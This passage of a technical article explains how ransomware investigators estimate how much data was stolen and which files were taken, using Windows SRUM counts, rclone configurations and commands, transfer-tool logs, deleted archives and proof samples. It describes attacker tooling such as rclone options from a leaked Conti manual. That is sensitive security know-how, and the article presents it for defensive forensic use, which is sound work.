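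Windows Server 2019 has another possible fallback, an optional feature called System Insights that an administrator has to install. According to Microsoft, it stores up to a year of measurements on the server itself, including the average bytes per second that each network adapter sent in each hour. An hourly average of 3.4 MB per second comes to 12.2 GB (3.4 × 3,600 seconds). The figure covers everything the adapter sent, including files that staff opened from the server, but a year of earlier Saturday nights is a much better baseline than seven days of firewall logs. OpenText's list of SRUM tables includes four labelled "SDP", for volumes, physical disks, processors and networks. These match the four kinds of data that System Insights collects, so the averages may be stored in SRUDB.dat.

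### When Windows writes and deletes the counts

Windows writes to the database about once an hour. Windows 8 first stores the counts in the registry, so its SOFTWARE hive may hold the most recent ones. Cohen described the same arrangement in 2019, but according to *Evidence of Execution*, Windows 10 and 11 no longer use the registry for this.

If the machine stops suddenly, the database may lack any activity since the last write. Most ransomware leaves Windows running so that the victim can read the ransom note, so the next write can still happen. The bigger danger is often that someone cuts the power. Suppose the attackers started encrypting the engineering firm's PC at 4 a.m., and an employee who got an alert cut the power at 4:05. Windows would never have written the 04:12 row, and the recorded total would be 50.3 GB. The firm's line can upload 40 megabits per second, so at most another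 15.9 GB could have left in the 53 minutes after the 03:12 write, and the investigator could put the total between 50.3 and 66.2 GB.

Whether SRUM records a program can depend on when the machine stops. In the Petya-type attack on the domain controller, the last trace of the attackers' remote-execution tool was at 22:55:44 on 9 February 2024. SRUM's final write came 16 seconds later and included a program that was probably the ransomware. If the machine had stopped 20 seconds earlier, the database might have had no record of that program.

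Older versions of Windows wrote the pending counts to the database at shutdown, but *Evidence of Execution* found this unreliable from Windows 10 version 2004 onwards, including Windows 11. In tests with two shutdowns less than ten minutes apart, the records reached the database only after the machine was restarted and left running until more than an hour had passed since the previous entry. If a machine is still on and the ransomware has finished, it is therefore better to disconnect it from the network and wait for the next hourly write before copying the database. If the machine is already off, an investigator could boot a copy of the disk with no network connection and leave it running for over an hour to see whether the missing rows appear. The tests did not establish whether this works after a power cut.

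SRUM normally keeps about 30 days of records, and often up to 60. On the domain controller, entries went back at least 59 days before the final write. That is long enough to cover most ransomware attacks from start to finish, even if the victim takes a few weeks to call for help. But when a machine has been off for weeks, Windows typically deletes rows older than 30 days as soon as it starts. This may destroy evidence of the attack, so investigators should copy the disk before switching the machine on. Windows snapshots may contain older versions of the database, if the attackers have not deleted them. The program EseCarve can sometimes recover deleted rows.

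### Whose traffic a row counts

Sources disagree about whether SRUM counts traffic that stays inside the network. *Analyzing the Windows SRUM Database* (Afonin, 2025) says that it leaves out local connections, but the same article wrongly says that SRUM records remote addresses, for which the network table has no column. *Evidence of Execution* says to expect a large count of bytes received when an employee copies company files to a laptop, which would be possible only if SRUM counts internal traffic. It is safer to assume that SRUM counts this traffic.

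For a program like rclone this makes little difference if it read the files from the PC's own disk and sent them only to cloud storage. It matters much more for Windows components that handle many kinds of traffic. When one computer reads files from another's shared folder, *Evidence of Execution* says the bytes should appear under explorer.exe, the program that displays folders, or something similar, but it reports no test of this. The bytes may instead appear under "System", because the part of Windows that fetches the files runs in the core of the operating system. On the computer that shares the folder, the outgoing bytes could be mixed with those of every employee who opened a file that hour. An investigator can check this by copying a file of known size between two machines running the same version of Windows and seeing which row grows.

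Windows often runs several services inside one host program, svchost.exe. One of them, the Background Intelligent Transfer Service, moves files on behalf of other programs. If an attacker uses it for an upload, the SRUM row will probably name the service and not the program that requested the transfer. PowerShell, the Windows scripting program, produces one count for all the scripts a user runs in it. If the attackers take files through a remote-management program, its count combines the stolen files with ordinary screen traffic. Comparing that count with the program's traffic in earlier weeks helps to separate the two, and SRUM usually has at least a month of data.

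SRUM may also count the same data twice on one machine. If a program sends data through a VPN, SRUM may count it once for the program and again for the VPN software. The same can happen when a program sends its traffic through a proxy (a program that forwards traffic) on the same computer. The interface column has separate codes for tunnels and for traffic that never leaves the machine, so the investigator should group the rows by interface before adding them up.

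### Machines that pass on other machines' data

The computer that uploads the data may never have stored it. Huntress' *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed* describes a February 2026 attack with INC ransomware. The attackers connected a shared folder to a computer as its F: drive, then ran restic, a legitimate backup program they had renamed winupdate.exe. They gave it a text file that apparently listed what to copy to cloud storage. Huntress couldn't retrieve that list before the computer went offline, so it is unclear how much data came from the F: drive. If the computer had a working SRUM database, the row for winupdate.exe would give the size of the upload but not where the files came from.

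Adding up the bytes sent by several machines can therefore count the same theft more than once. If one PC sends 60 GB to a second, which uploads it, both have 60 GB under bytes sent and the sum is 120 GB, but only the 60 GB sent by the second PC left the network. The firewall log, if it survives, shows which machine made the upload. Without it, a good sign that a machine was passing data on is that it received a similar amount shortly before sending.

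A relay's byte counts can sometimes indicate file volume as well. Suppose the thieves had pulled the firm's 90 GB of design drawings onto an employee's PC, compressed them there and uploaded the archive. The PC would have received about 93 GB, including protocol overhead, and sent about 60 GB. The amount received is close to the size of the original files, and the amount sent is close to the transferred bytes. This works only if the PC fetched each file once and had little other incoming traffic.

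### How accurate the counts are

The counts include protocol overhead and any data the computer resent, according to *Evidence of Execution*, so they should be slightly higher than the amount of data the program sent. The difference is hard to estimate because there appears to be no published controlled test that compares SRUM counts with transfers of known size.

The closest thing to a test of SRUM's byte counts is a single informal demonstration in *An Overview of SRUM Forensics* (2022). It describes transferring a 655 KB document from a Windows 10 machine through a remote-control program of the kind attackers use, then reading the database with SRUM-DUMP. SRUM had counted 716,000 bytes sent, which is 9.3% more than the document's size if a kilobyte means 1,000 bytes and 6.8% more if it means 1,024.

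Ordinary packet headers account for only about 3.6%. Much of the rest was probably the remote-control program's own traffic, such as its replies to commands, which would be about the same size however large the document was. An extra few tens of kilobytes would be negligible on a 60 GB upload, but a 9.3% error would mean the program had sent only about 55 GB. One small transfer isn't enough to tell whether the excess stays fixed or grows with the size of the upload.

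An investigator can get a better answer by repeating the test at a realistic size. They would install the same build of Windows, upload perhaps 20 GB with the same transfer program, wait for the next hourly write and compare the totals. Doing this several times would also show how much the result varies.

A more serious error occurs when the counting stops altogether. Intel's *How to fix the Windows\* Network Data Usage (NDU) monitoring driver* explains that its Killer network software, which comes with some PCs, can conflict with the counting driver, which leads to the driver being stopped or disabled. Ctrl.blog's *Fixing the Windows 10 Data usage report when it stops counting data* found that some older firewall and security products also stop Windows from updating its data-usage report, which probably relies on the same driver. In that case, the report still listed software that the user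 had removed at least a week earlier.

Before concluding that a program sent nothing, the investigator should check whether SRUM has network rows for ordinary programs, such as the web browser, in the same hours. If those rows are missing too, SRUM had probably stopped counting network traffic.

### Linux servers, storage appliances and virtual-machine hosts

SRUM exists only on Windows, and many organisations keep their largest collections of files on other systems. Linux counts the bytes each network interface has sent, but it doesn't record which program sent them, and the count resets when the machine restarts. Some administrators install software that saves these counts every few minutes, which lets the investigator work out hourly totals for the whole machine, much as with System Insights. Storage appliances and virtual-machine hosts may keep similar performance graphs.

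SRUM records a transfer program's byte count on the computer where the program ran. If the attackers opened a storage appliance's folders from a Windows 11 PC and uploaded the files from there, the PC's SRUM database should have the byte count even though the appliance has none. Investigators should therefore collect SRUM from every desktop and laptop the attackers used, including those that held nothing worth stealing.

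If the program ran on the appliance or the Linux server, SRUM has no record of it, and the byte count has to come from the network. The same is true if the attackers copied a virtual machine's entire disk from the host. Even if Windows inside that virtual machine has an intact SRUM database, the database won't show the copy, because the host sent the data.

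## What rclone and other transfer tools leave behind

SRUM can show that a program named svchelper.exe sent 60 GB from the engineering firm's file server, but not where the data went or which files the program read. The program's settings and commands can sometimes supply that information. Such a program often turns out to be rclone, which the thieves used at Capita. *Detecting Rclone*, by the security company NCC Group, reports that the company frequently finds rclone in ransomware cases.

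Rclone is free, and many organisations use it for ordinary backups. It copies files to more than 70 cloud-storage products, or to any server that accepts standard transfer protocols. The user first defines a destination, which usually leaves a configuration file on the disk. They then run a command to copy a source folder there, which often leaves nothing behind.

Attackers tend to rename rclone. NCC Group found a copy called svchost.exe, the name of a genuine Windows component, and Schoenfeld and Didier's *Transferring leverage in a ransomware attack* shows one called sihosts.exe. Renaming the file doesn't change the description inside it, "Rsync for cloud storage", so investigators can search for that text. An attacker could edit the description too, but that takes more effort.

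### The configuration file

Suppose the attack on the engineering firm took place in late November 2026, and the investigator finds this file, named rclone.conf, on the PC:

```
[store]
type = mega
user = k.brandt88@example.com
pass = Zx3vQ9...

[gdrive2]
type = drive
scope = drive
token = {"access_token":"ya29...","refresh_token":"1//0g...",
         "expiry":"2026-03-14T21:11:36Z"}
```

Each block defines one destination. The word in brackets is a nickname the attacker chose, which appears in commands as "store:". The "type" line gives the provider, here MEGA (a cloud-storage company) and Google Drive. The remaining lines hold whatever rclone needs to log in.

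For MEGA, rclone stores an email address and a scrambled password. According to rclone's instructions, the scrambling is not secure, because the program can reverse it. It only stops someone from reading the password over the user's shoulder. For Google Drive, rclone stores an unscrambled token, a long string that grants access without a password.

Judging by its expiry time, the token was probably issued at about 20:11 UTC on 14 March, eight months before the attack. Google's access tokens usually last an hour, and rclone saves each new one in the file. The attackers may have brought the file from another job, in which case the Google account could have nothing to do with this theft.

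Rclone's configuration file shows where data could go. It contains no file names, file counts or byte totals, and it doesn't prove that anyone uploaded anything. Not finding a readable configuration file doesn't rule out rclone, because the attacker can delete the file, encrypt it, keep it elsewhere or put the login details in the command instead.

The usual location of rclone's configuration file depends on the version. NCC Group recovered one from the .config\rclone folder in a user's profile, but in April 2021 rclone's developers changed the Windows default to the AppData folder, where Ndong later found another. Searching the whole disk for text such as "type = mega" is safer than checking only those two folders.

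Some rclone configuration files also contain a block of the type "crypt", which makes rclone encrypt everything before sending it, usually including the file names. This hardly changes the file sizes, but the provider then holds only unreadable names, and an investigator would need the passwords in that block to decode them.

### Whether rclone lists the files it sent

Ndong tested rclone 1.63.1 at the French security company Synacktiv in 2023, using default settings and Windows' normal logging. He left out Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records far more activity, because his team rarely finds it on victims' machines. Windows kept traces of the program's location and the time it last ran, but neither Windows nor rclone recorded which files it had copied, and the graphical version left no additional traces.

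Later versions have more logging options, all off by default. Rclone's *Changelog* (2025) shows that version 1.70.0, from June 2025, added Windows event logging. Version 1.71.0 added an option to save the results of a copy, according to Rclone's release notes. By default, version 1.75.1, from August 2026, still sets no log file and leaves Windows event logging off, according to Rclone's *log* (2026). The Linux distribution Debian (2026) packaged version 1.75.2 in October, so these defaults are close to current.

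Even if an attacker has rclone write a log file, the log may not list the files that were copied. Rclone's source code puts messages about transfers at the "info" level, which the user has to request with the option `-v`. By default, rclone logs only notices and errors, so it lists files that failed to copy, but the log of a successful theft could be almost empty. With `-v`, rclone writes a line for each file it copies and regular running totals in binary units.

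Legitimate users have the same problem. Richard, a member of rclone's forum, had to stop a 40-hour transfer of about 2 TB that had reached 99% with errors. He asked where to find the automatic log, but rclone hadn't kept one.

### Where a command line can survive

The most valuable trace is usually the command itself, because it names the source folder and any rules for choosing files. It can survive in several places:

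- **Scripts.** Attackers who reuse a command often save it in a script. They may encode it in Base64, which turns data into plain letters and digits and is easy to reverse.
- **Scheduled tasks.** Windows stores the program and options for each task in a file under C:\Windows\System32\Tasks. Deleting the task removes the file.
- **PowerShell history.** Recent versions of Windows save commands that a user types into a PowerShell window in a text file called ConsoleHost_history.txt. They don't do this for the older Command Prompt.
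- **Process records.** Windows can log the full command line of every program it starts, but an administrator has to switch this on. Ndong strongly recommends it, since without it his tests of command-line tools found no trace of the files.
- **Endpoint-security records.** Products that watch computers for attacks often record command lines and send them to the vendor's servers, out of the attacker's reach.
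- **Memory.** A running program's command line is in the computer's memory, and fragments may remain in the page file or hibernation file.

NCC Group gives the example command `rclone.exe copy E: remote:data`, which copies everything on the E: drive to a folder called "data" at the destination nicknamed "remote". In the cases NCC Group describes, attackers browsed a file server's shared drives and then used rclone to copy from them. A source path that begins with two backslashes refers to a shared folder on another computer, so the machine that ran the command only relayed the files.

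Hirano and Kobayashi reproduce a longer example from the leaked Conti manual. It copies a local folder to MEGA with several options, some of which affect how an investigator should interpret the other evidence.

The `-q` option suppresses all output except errors, so even if the attacker had added a log file, it would list no successful transfers. The `--ignore-existing` option skips any file already at the destination, so an attacker who ran the command three times did not necessarily send the data three times.

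The `--bwlimit` option is useful for measurement because it caps the upload speed, here at 5 binary megabytes per second. At that cap, a five-hour upload can transfer at most about 94 GB (5 × 1,048,576 bytes per second × 18,000 seconds), however fast the internet connection is. The example's `--transfers` and `--multi-thread-streams` options control parallel transfers and are much less informative. When Hirano and Kobayashi varied all three options on a connection of up to one gigabit per second, the parallel settings had little effect on the number of packets compared with the speed limit.

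### Calculating the selection size

An investigator can also use a recovered command to estimate the volume of files stolen. They take a backup from just before the theft, apply the attacker's source path and filters to it, and add up the sizes of the matching files. This total, the selection size, is what the command would have copied if it had run to the end.

Rclone's `size` command counts the files in a folder and totals their sizes. Rclone's documentation lists the same filter options for `size` as for copying, so the investigator can run it with the attacker's filters, ideally in the version of Rclone the attacker used.

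Suppose the engineering firm's attackers did not build an archive, and the investigator finds this command in a scheduled task that started at 23:00 UTC on Saturday 28 November:

```
svchelper.exe copy D:\Shared store:fs1 --include "*.pdf"
  --max-age 2y --max-size 50M
```

It copies PDF files that someone changed within the past two years and that are no larger than 50 binary megabytes. The investigator restores Friday night's backup to a drive labelled R: and runs:

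```
rclone size R:\Shared --include "*.pdf"
  --max-age 2024-11-28T23:00:00Z --max-size 50M
```

Only the age limit filter has changed. "2y" means two years before the command runs, so the investigator has to replace it with a fixed date. RcloneView, which makes a graphical program for rclone, notes that the age filters accept such dates and compare times in UTC. If the investigator kept "2y" and ran the command three weeks after the theft, it would leave out the oldest three weeks of files. If the files were spread evenly over the two years, this would lower the total by about 1.7 GB.

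Adding the filters one at a time shows what each does:

| Filters applied to the backup of D:\Shared | Files | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 212,000 | 412 GB |
| Names ending in ".pdf" or ".PDF" | 68,000 | 118 GB |
| Names ending in ".pdf" only | 51,000 | 84 GB |
| Changed in the two years before the theft | 43,500 | 66 GB |
| No larger than 50 binary megabytes | 43,400 | 57.6 GB |

The selected files total 57.6 GB, which rclone would display as about 53.6 GiB, along with the exact number of bytes. The flow records showed 60 GB going to the storage company, or 57.9 GB after removing packet headers. The 0.3 GB difference is about what web encryption and 43,400 separate upload requests might add. The close match is good evidence that the upload finished or nearly finished, because the filters came from the attacker's command and nobody adjusted them to fit the network total.

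#### Reading the filters correctly

The third row of the table matters because rclone's patterns are case-sensitive unless the attacker added `--ignore-case`. Windows treats "letter.pdf" and "letter.PDF" as the same name, so an investigator who searched the backup with Windows' own tools would count another 17,000 files from the firm's older scanner. Rclone's *Filtering, includes and excludes* describes several other rules that can change the total:

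- A plain number in a size limit means binary kilobytes. `--max-size 50` excludes every file over about 51 KB, a very different selection from `--max-size 50M`.
- A pattern that begins with a slash applies only at the top of the source folder. `/*.pdf` would miss PDFs in every subfolder.
- The first rule that matches a file decides whether rclone copies it, and rclone checks "include" rules before "exclude" rules, whatever order the attacker typed them in. An attacker who wrote `--exclude "/Archive/**" --include "*.pdf"` probably meant to skip the Archive folder, but rclone would still copy its PDFs.
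- The option `--files-from` takes a list of named files and overrides the other filters. Rclone reports no error if a listed file doesn't exist, so the investigator has to check which ones were in the backup.

Rclone can also display its combined list of rules with `--dump filters`, which is a good way to check a complicated command.

#### When the selection size is wrong

If someone interrupted the transfer, the size of the selection is an upper limit on the amount stolen. If the firewall had recorded only 31 GB, the uploaded data would come to about 30 GB, roughly half the selection, and the command wouldn't show which files that half included. Rclone sends several files at once and has to restart any unfinished file after an interruption, so some of those 30 GB could be repeated data.

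The selection size is much too high a ceiling when the attacker tries to copy a whole drive. If the command had been `copy D:\Shared store:fs1`, with no filters, the selection size would be 412 GB. Uploading that much at 40 megabits per second would take almost 23 hours, so the five-hour upload could not have finished, and the network total would be a far better estimate of what was stolen.

The selection size isn't a ceiling if the backup differs from the live data. If staff saved 9 GB of new PDFs on Saturday afternoon, rclone could have copied them, but Friday's backup wouldn't contain them. Files staff deleted on Saturday cause the opposite error. Backup software may skip certain folders or files in use, and a careless restore can give every file a new modification date, which makes the age filter useless. The attacker's account may also have lacked permission to open some files.

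A selection size covers only one command, and the attackers may have stolen more data with others that left no trace. If the network total is well above the selection size, the most likely explanations are another command, repeated uploads or an outdated backup.

### What other transfer tools record

Ndong tested four other free programs in the same way as rclone. GoodSync and FreeFileSync keep folders synchronised, WinSCP copies files to servers, and Megatools is a set of commands for MEGA.

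| Tool and version | File names by default? | File sizes by default? | What it leaves, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rclone 1.63.1 | No | No | At most a configuration file, in AppData\Roaming\rclone |
| Megatools 1.11.1 | No | No | A cache file in the user's temporary folder |
| WinSCP 6.1.1 | No | No | Recent local folders and remote destinations, in the user's part of the registry |
| GoodSync 12.3 | Yes | Yes, for each file | A log of each session, in AppData\Local\GoodSync |
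| FreeFileSync 12.5 | Yes | A total for the session | A web-page report of each session, in AppData\Roaming\FreeFileSync\Logs |

GoodSync's logs are the most useful for measuring a theft. Each line gives the time and the file's source, destination and size in bytes. One of Ndong's sample logs lists three PDFs of 411,227, 492,371 and 886,796 bytes, which add up to 1.79 MB.

FreeFileSync's reports need more care, because counting every "creating file" line as a stolen file can count the same file twice. In one of the tests, the program logged that it was creating a PDF on the server, then logged an error because the server had refused permission. It logged a successful attempt about a minute later. The error reports show which attempts failed, so they need to be read with the normal ones.

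WinSCP's registry entries show which local folder the user last had open. The size of that folder is a poor estimate of how much was stolen, since the user may have copied only one file from it or opened it after copying files from elsewhere. The only timestamp is when the registry entry last changed. The portable version stores the same information in a temporary configuration file. If logging is on, WinSCP records each file's name and size and whether the upload succeeded, but Ndong thinks attackers are unlikely to turn it on.

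These results cover one 2023 version of each tool. An attacker can also turn off GoodSync's and FreeFileSync's logs, so an empty log folder on a machine with GoodSync installed doesn't show that nobody used GoodSync.

Some ransomware groups wrote their own theft programs, such as LockBit's StealBit and the Exmatter program used with BlackMatter and BlackCat ransomware. The developers had no reason to make these programs keep a log that a victim could find. But such a program may contain its upload destination and a list of the file types to steal. If a malware analyst can extract that list, the investigator can apply it to a backup and calculate a selection size, as with an rclone command.

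### Records at the destination

The cloud-storage provider that received the data often has the best record of what arrived. It may have the account holder's contact and payment details, login addresses, upload times, the amount of data stored and a list of files. Investigators can identify the provider and the account from the configuration file.

Providers generally won't give a customer's records to a victim without a court order or a request from the police. In the United States, government investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek an order. A victim can ask the provider to suspend the account and keep the data, but the provider may refuse, so it makes sense to report the account to the police on the day someone finds it.

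Investigators need to act quickly because attackers may move the stolen data out of the cloud account. NCC Group found strong signs that Conti's affiliates followed their manual and copied stolen data from MEGA to another server. In all the cases NCC Group had seen, the theft came well before the ransomware, often by days, so the account may be empty by the time the victim finds the configuration file. Even then, the provider's records of earlier uploads and deletions could show how much data it held.

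MEGA can generally provide account records and file sizes but not readable file names or contents, because files are encrypted on the user's computer with keys that MEGA does not hold. Reading the names and contents requires the account password, which is often stored in rclone.conf.

Police sometimes obtain the stolen files by seizing a server, and the authorities returned stolen data to Ireland's health service. When police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid the group to delete it. Investigators still need to check a seized copy against other evidence, because the attackers may have deleted part of it or mixed it with files from other victims.

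### Logging in with the attacker's password

An investigator with a working configuration file could run `rclone size store:` and learn within minutes how much data the account holds. `rclone lsl store:` would list every file with its size and date. With that output, the investigator could determine most of what can only be estimated from firewall totals and selection sizes, but running either command may be a crime.

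The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access. The account is on the provider's computers, and a victim who finds the password on its own server still has no permission from the provider or the account holder to log in.

An investigator who logs in to the account holding the stolen files could intrude on another victim, because attackers sometimes use accounts and servers they have hijacked. The account may also hold the medical or payroll records of companies that never agreed to let the investigator see them, possibly in a country with different laws. The argument for logging in is that the files belong to the victim, the account holder is a criminal, and a prosecutor would have little reason to bring charges. That may often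 be true in practice, but the argument requires the investigator to know whose account it is.

Logging in from a new address may also alert the attackers, who can then delete everything. It changes the account's access records too, which gives a defence lawyer a reason to question them. It is safer to copy the configuration file, leave the account alone and give the details to the police, who can seek authority to use them.

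#### The recovery from INC's backup storage

Cyber Centaurs, a US forensics firm, found traces of the backup program restic while investigating an attack by the INC ransomware group on an American company. Huntress's investigators also found INC using restic, under the name winupdate.exe. The attackers had not used restic to steal this client's data, but they had left a PowerShell script, new.ps1, with the keys to an online storage account, the address of a restic backup store and the password that decrypted it.

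The firm guessed that INC reused the same storage across attacks. It compiled possible store names from traces of restic it had seen before, then wrote a script that tried each name with the attackers' settings. The script used restic to list the snapshots, or dated backups, in each store. These listings include times, computer names and folder paths, which can be enough to identify a victim without opening any files. Ordinary cloud-storage tools would have shown only encrypted blocks with meaningless names.

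The stores held data from twelve US organisations, none of them clients of the firm. Cyber Centaurs decrypted and preserved the data, then worked with law enforcement to confirm whose it was. The firm calls the search "forensic enumeration, not intrusion", arguing that it exploited no flaw and changed nothing. Access can be unauthorised without doing either, so this doesn't settle whether the search was legal. Trying names beyond the one in the client's script is also harder to defend than reading a single store that might contain the client's own files. In its account, the firm gives no legal basis for the access and mentions law enforcement only after the decryption.

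The recovery received wide coverage, but the details come from one source, the firm Cyber Centaurs. Its 27 January press release (Cyber Centaurs, 2026) says independent reporting confirms the outcome. But the news site BleepingComputer, whose report appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *INC ransomware opsec fail allowed data recovery for 12 US orgs*, says the firm shared the details. SC Media's *INC ransomware data recovered due to operational security lapse* relies on BleepingComputer, and Apostol (2026), in *INC Ransom Backup Server Security Fail Enabled 12 US Companies to Recover*, gives the same outline. Huntress separately found INC using restic in the same disguise, which makes the technical account plausible but doesn't confirm the twelve victims or the recovery.

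Cyber Centaurs has not said how much data it recovered, so nobody can compare the amount with earlier estimates of those thefts. Restic's `stats` command could supply both the space a backup takes up in storage and the size of the files once restored. These can differ because restic removes duplicate blocks before uploading and can compress the rest. For a company with many copies of the same documents, the restored size could be several times the stored size.

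## Working out which files were taken

A recovered rclone command shows which files the attackers selected. When no command survives, investigators look for the archive the attackers packed and the files they later show as proof of the theft.

### What a deleted archive leaves behind

Attackers who stage data often delete the archive after uploading it. NTFS, the Windows file system, keeps each file's name, size, dates and location on the disk in a database called the Master File Table (MFT). IBM's *Disk forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* explains that deleting a file only marks its MFT entry and disk space as free for reuse. Until Windows reuses the entry, an investigator may still be able to read, for example, that someone created a 57.8 GB file called fs1.zip at 21:10 on Saturday.

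NTFS also keeps two journals of recent changes, the $LogFile and the USN Journal. They can show that an archive was created, renamed or deleted even after its MFT entry is gone. Their size is limited, so new entries replace old ones. On a busy disk they may go back only a few days, and the heavy disk activity of packing thousands of files shortens that period further.

The MFT entry gives the archive's size but not its contents. To find out what was in it, the investigator has to recover at least part of the archive, usually by file carving (searching free disk space for the byte patterns that mark known file types). A ZIP archive ends with a table of contents that lists each file's name, original size and compressed size. For 41,000 scanned letters, the table would be only 5 or 6 MB, so it can survive when most of the archive is gone. Ordinary ZIP encryption leaves the names readable, but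 the 7z and RAR formats can encrypt them too.

Carving works less well on solid-state drives, which often erase freed space soon after a deletion. IBM therefore advises copying the disk as early as possible.

### From archive size to file volume

If the table of contents survives, adding up the original sizes gives the file volume. If only the archive's size survives, the investigator has to estimate how far the contents shrank. The same 57.8 GB archive could hold very different amounts, as these illustrative ratios show:

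| Contents | Compressed size as a share of the original | File volume |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned letters | 97% | about 60 GB |
| Design drawings | 64% | about 90 GB |
| Text exports from a database | 15% | about 385 GB |

Measuring the compression ratio is better than guessing it. The investigator can restore the likely folders from a backup and compress them with the same program and settings the attackers used. If one folder compresses to almost exactly 57.8 GB, it is probably the one they packed.

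The archive's size can also help show whether it left the network. The engineering firm's upload was 57.9 GB excluding packet headers, so a 57.8 GB archive created shortly beforehand very likely left in full. If the upload had been only 20 GB, most of the archive would not have left the network.

### IBM's test with 5,000 deleted files

IBM's X-Force team staged a theft to see what it could recover. In the scenario, an attacker took 5,000 files from a company's shared folder, compressed them into archives for upload and then deleted them.

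The team searched the free space on a copy of the disk for the network address of the computer the files had come from. It found fragments of a progress report listing files copied from a share called "Company". IBM considers it likely, but unproven, that those files had reached the disk.

The team then searched for file names found in the fragments. A search for "Sales_Strategy_" led them to the MFT, and they used a free tool to extract its entries for deleted files. This took many hours and recovered the names and timestamps of about 2,000 of the 5,000 files. The attacker had also deleted the folders, so the full paths were difficult and sometimes impossible to rebuild. Without a full path, a name like "Budget.xlsx" could match dozens of files in a backup.

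NTFS stores very small files inside the MFT. The team found output there from the compression program 7-Zip, listing the names, locations and sizes of files it had packed. The $LogFile also contained names from the earlier searches.

IBM's *Memory forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* describes how the team then examined a capture of the computer's memory. A text search for relevant file names returned more than 80,000 results, an average of 16 for each of the 5,000 files. The same names appeared repeatedly, so the number of results is a poor measure of the number of files. Some results included the full paths missing from the disk. The memory also held the attacker's staging command, which included the ZIP file's password, "findme111". IBM regards opening a recovered archive with its password as the most accurate way to determine which files an attacker staged.

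IBM does not report how many different names the memory search found, or whether the team recovered the archive. The 40% recovery rate from the MFT comes from a single test. In a real case, the rate depends on how soon someone copies the disk and how much the computer writes to it before then.

A real investigator would also not know there had been 5,000 files. The 2,000 recovered names would be a minimum, and multiplying them by 2.5 would make sense only if the investigator knew the recovery rate was 40%. It is better to look the names up in a backup. If they are scattered across every part of four project folders that together hold 5,100 files, the attackers probably took the whole folders. If they are all invoices, the attackers probably selected files by name or type.

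### What browsing and searching prove

Windows keeps several records of what a user looks at. Registry entries called shellbags record folders the user opened, sometimes including folders that no longer exist. Opening a document usually creates a shortcut containing the document's path, size and dates. Windows may also keep the words a user typed into a folder window's search box.

These traces show that somebody using the account took an interest in certain data, but not that they copied it. Attackers can also copy a folder without leaving any browsing traces, because rclone reads files without opening a folder window. Some attackers work through tools that run in memory and write little to disk, but Kroll notes that such tools are awkward for looking through files, so their users usually leave some clues.

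The investigator has to separate the attacker's activity from that of the employee whose account the attacker used, normally by matching file activity to the attacker's logon sessions. The investigator also has to check whether files were opened before or after encryption, because Kroll's examiners often see attackers open files afterwards to check that the ransomware worked rather than to choose what to steal. A file's "last accessed" date is weak evidence because Windows does not always update it, and backup software, virus scanners and the ransomware can all change it.

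Kroll treats each of these traces as circumstantial and looks for several on the same machine. A search for "confidential", followed by a new archive and a visit to a file-sharing site, is much stronger evidence of theft than the search alone.

Access can matter even if no file left the network. An attacker who opened a passport scan over a remote connection has seen it and could have photographed the screen. Under European data-protection law, unauthorised access to personal data is itself a breach.

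### Tracing proof files to a server

Attackers choose proof files to persuade the victim, and WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, gives contracts and internal emails as typical examples. Sometimes the only proof is a remark about the victim's data. In May 2025 someone hacked the LockBit ransomware group and published its database, which included 208 negotiation chats. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) analysed 51 of these chats in *Inside LockBit* and found affiliates citing victims' insurance contracts and, in one case, a victim's bank balance. An investigator can look for the statement showing that balance, as they would for a sample document.

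The first check is whether the files are real. In early 2026 a group calling itself 0APT published a long list of victims it had never attacked, and Recorded Future's *Dealing with AI-Generated Extortion* describes both the list and the supposed leaked data as invented. Most types of file begin with fixed identifying bytes, and Clark, writing for the security company Searchlight Cyber, notes that 0APT's files lacked them. A more careful forger would include those bytes, so comparing the samples with the victim's own records is a better test.

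The matching works like this:

1. Save each sample as it arrived and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Changing one letter changes the hash, but renaming the file does not.
2. Search the backups for the same hash. The live copies are little use if the ransomware has encrypted them, because encryption changes their hashes.
3. If nothing matches, search by name, size and distinctive phrases. The attackers may have blacked out part of a document or sent a screenshot of it.
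4. Compare the sample with dated versions of the file. A payroll sheet that includes a change from Thursday afternoon must have left after that change. If it lacks Friday's change, it probably left before Friday's, unless the attackers found an older copy.
5. List every place that held that version, including laptops, mailboxes, cloud folders and the backups themselves.
6. Look for a place that appears on every list.

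Suppose a freight company with four servers receives three sample files. Its backups show where copies existed at the time of the attack:

| Sample | Main file server | Personnel server | Mail server | Archive server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contract | Same hash | None | Same hash | Same hash |
| October payroll | Same hash | Same hash | None | Same hash |
| Board minutes | Same hash | None | Same hash | Older version |

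Two servers, the main file server and the archive server, held files with the same names as all three samples. The archive server's copy of the board minutes was an older version with a different hash, so only the main file server could have supplied all three samples by itself.

The attackers may instead have taken the files from more than one server. The mail server held the contract and the minutes, and the personnel and archive servers each held the payroll. So the investigator checks the logon records. If they are complete and show that the attackers never reached the mail server, the minutes must have come from the main file server, provided no laptop or other device held a copy. If no server had held all three files, the attackers would have used at least two sources, or a single source missing from the inventory.

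The investigator can use the result to decide where to look next for SRUM records, deleted archives and traces of transfer tools, but not to determine how much data was stolen. If the main file server holds 1.8 TB, the samples show that the attackers could read at least part of it, but don't show that they copied all of it.

A genuine sample may also come from outside the victim's network. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records, including clients' business contacts and pricing details, from Klue, a market-intelligence company. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have kept the victims' names and samples of the data. A Klue client that received one of those samples could match it to its own sales records even though nobody had broken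 into its network. The sample also would not show that the sender held the rest of the data.

### Why a sample cannot be scaled up

If an investigator draws 20 files at random from a stolen set and 12 contain passport scans, probably about 60% of the set does too, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. This estimate works because every file was equally likely to be drawn. But attackers pick the sample files most likely to frighten the victim, so if 12 of 20 contain passport scans, those might be the only 12 they have.

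The number of samples is equally uninformative. The engineering firm's three payroll sheets, for example, set a minimum of only three stolen files.

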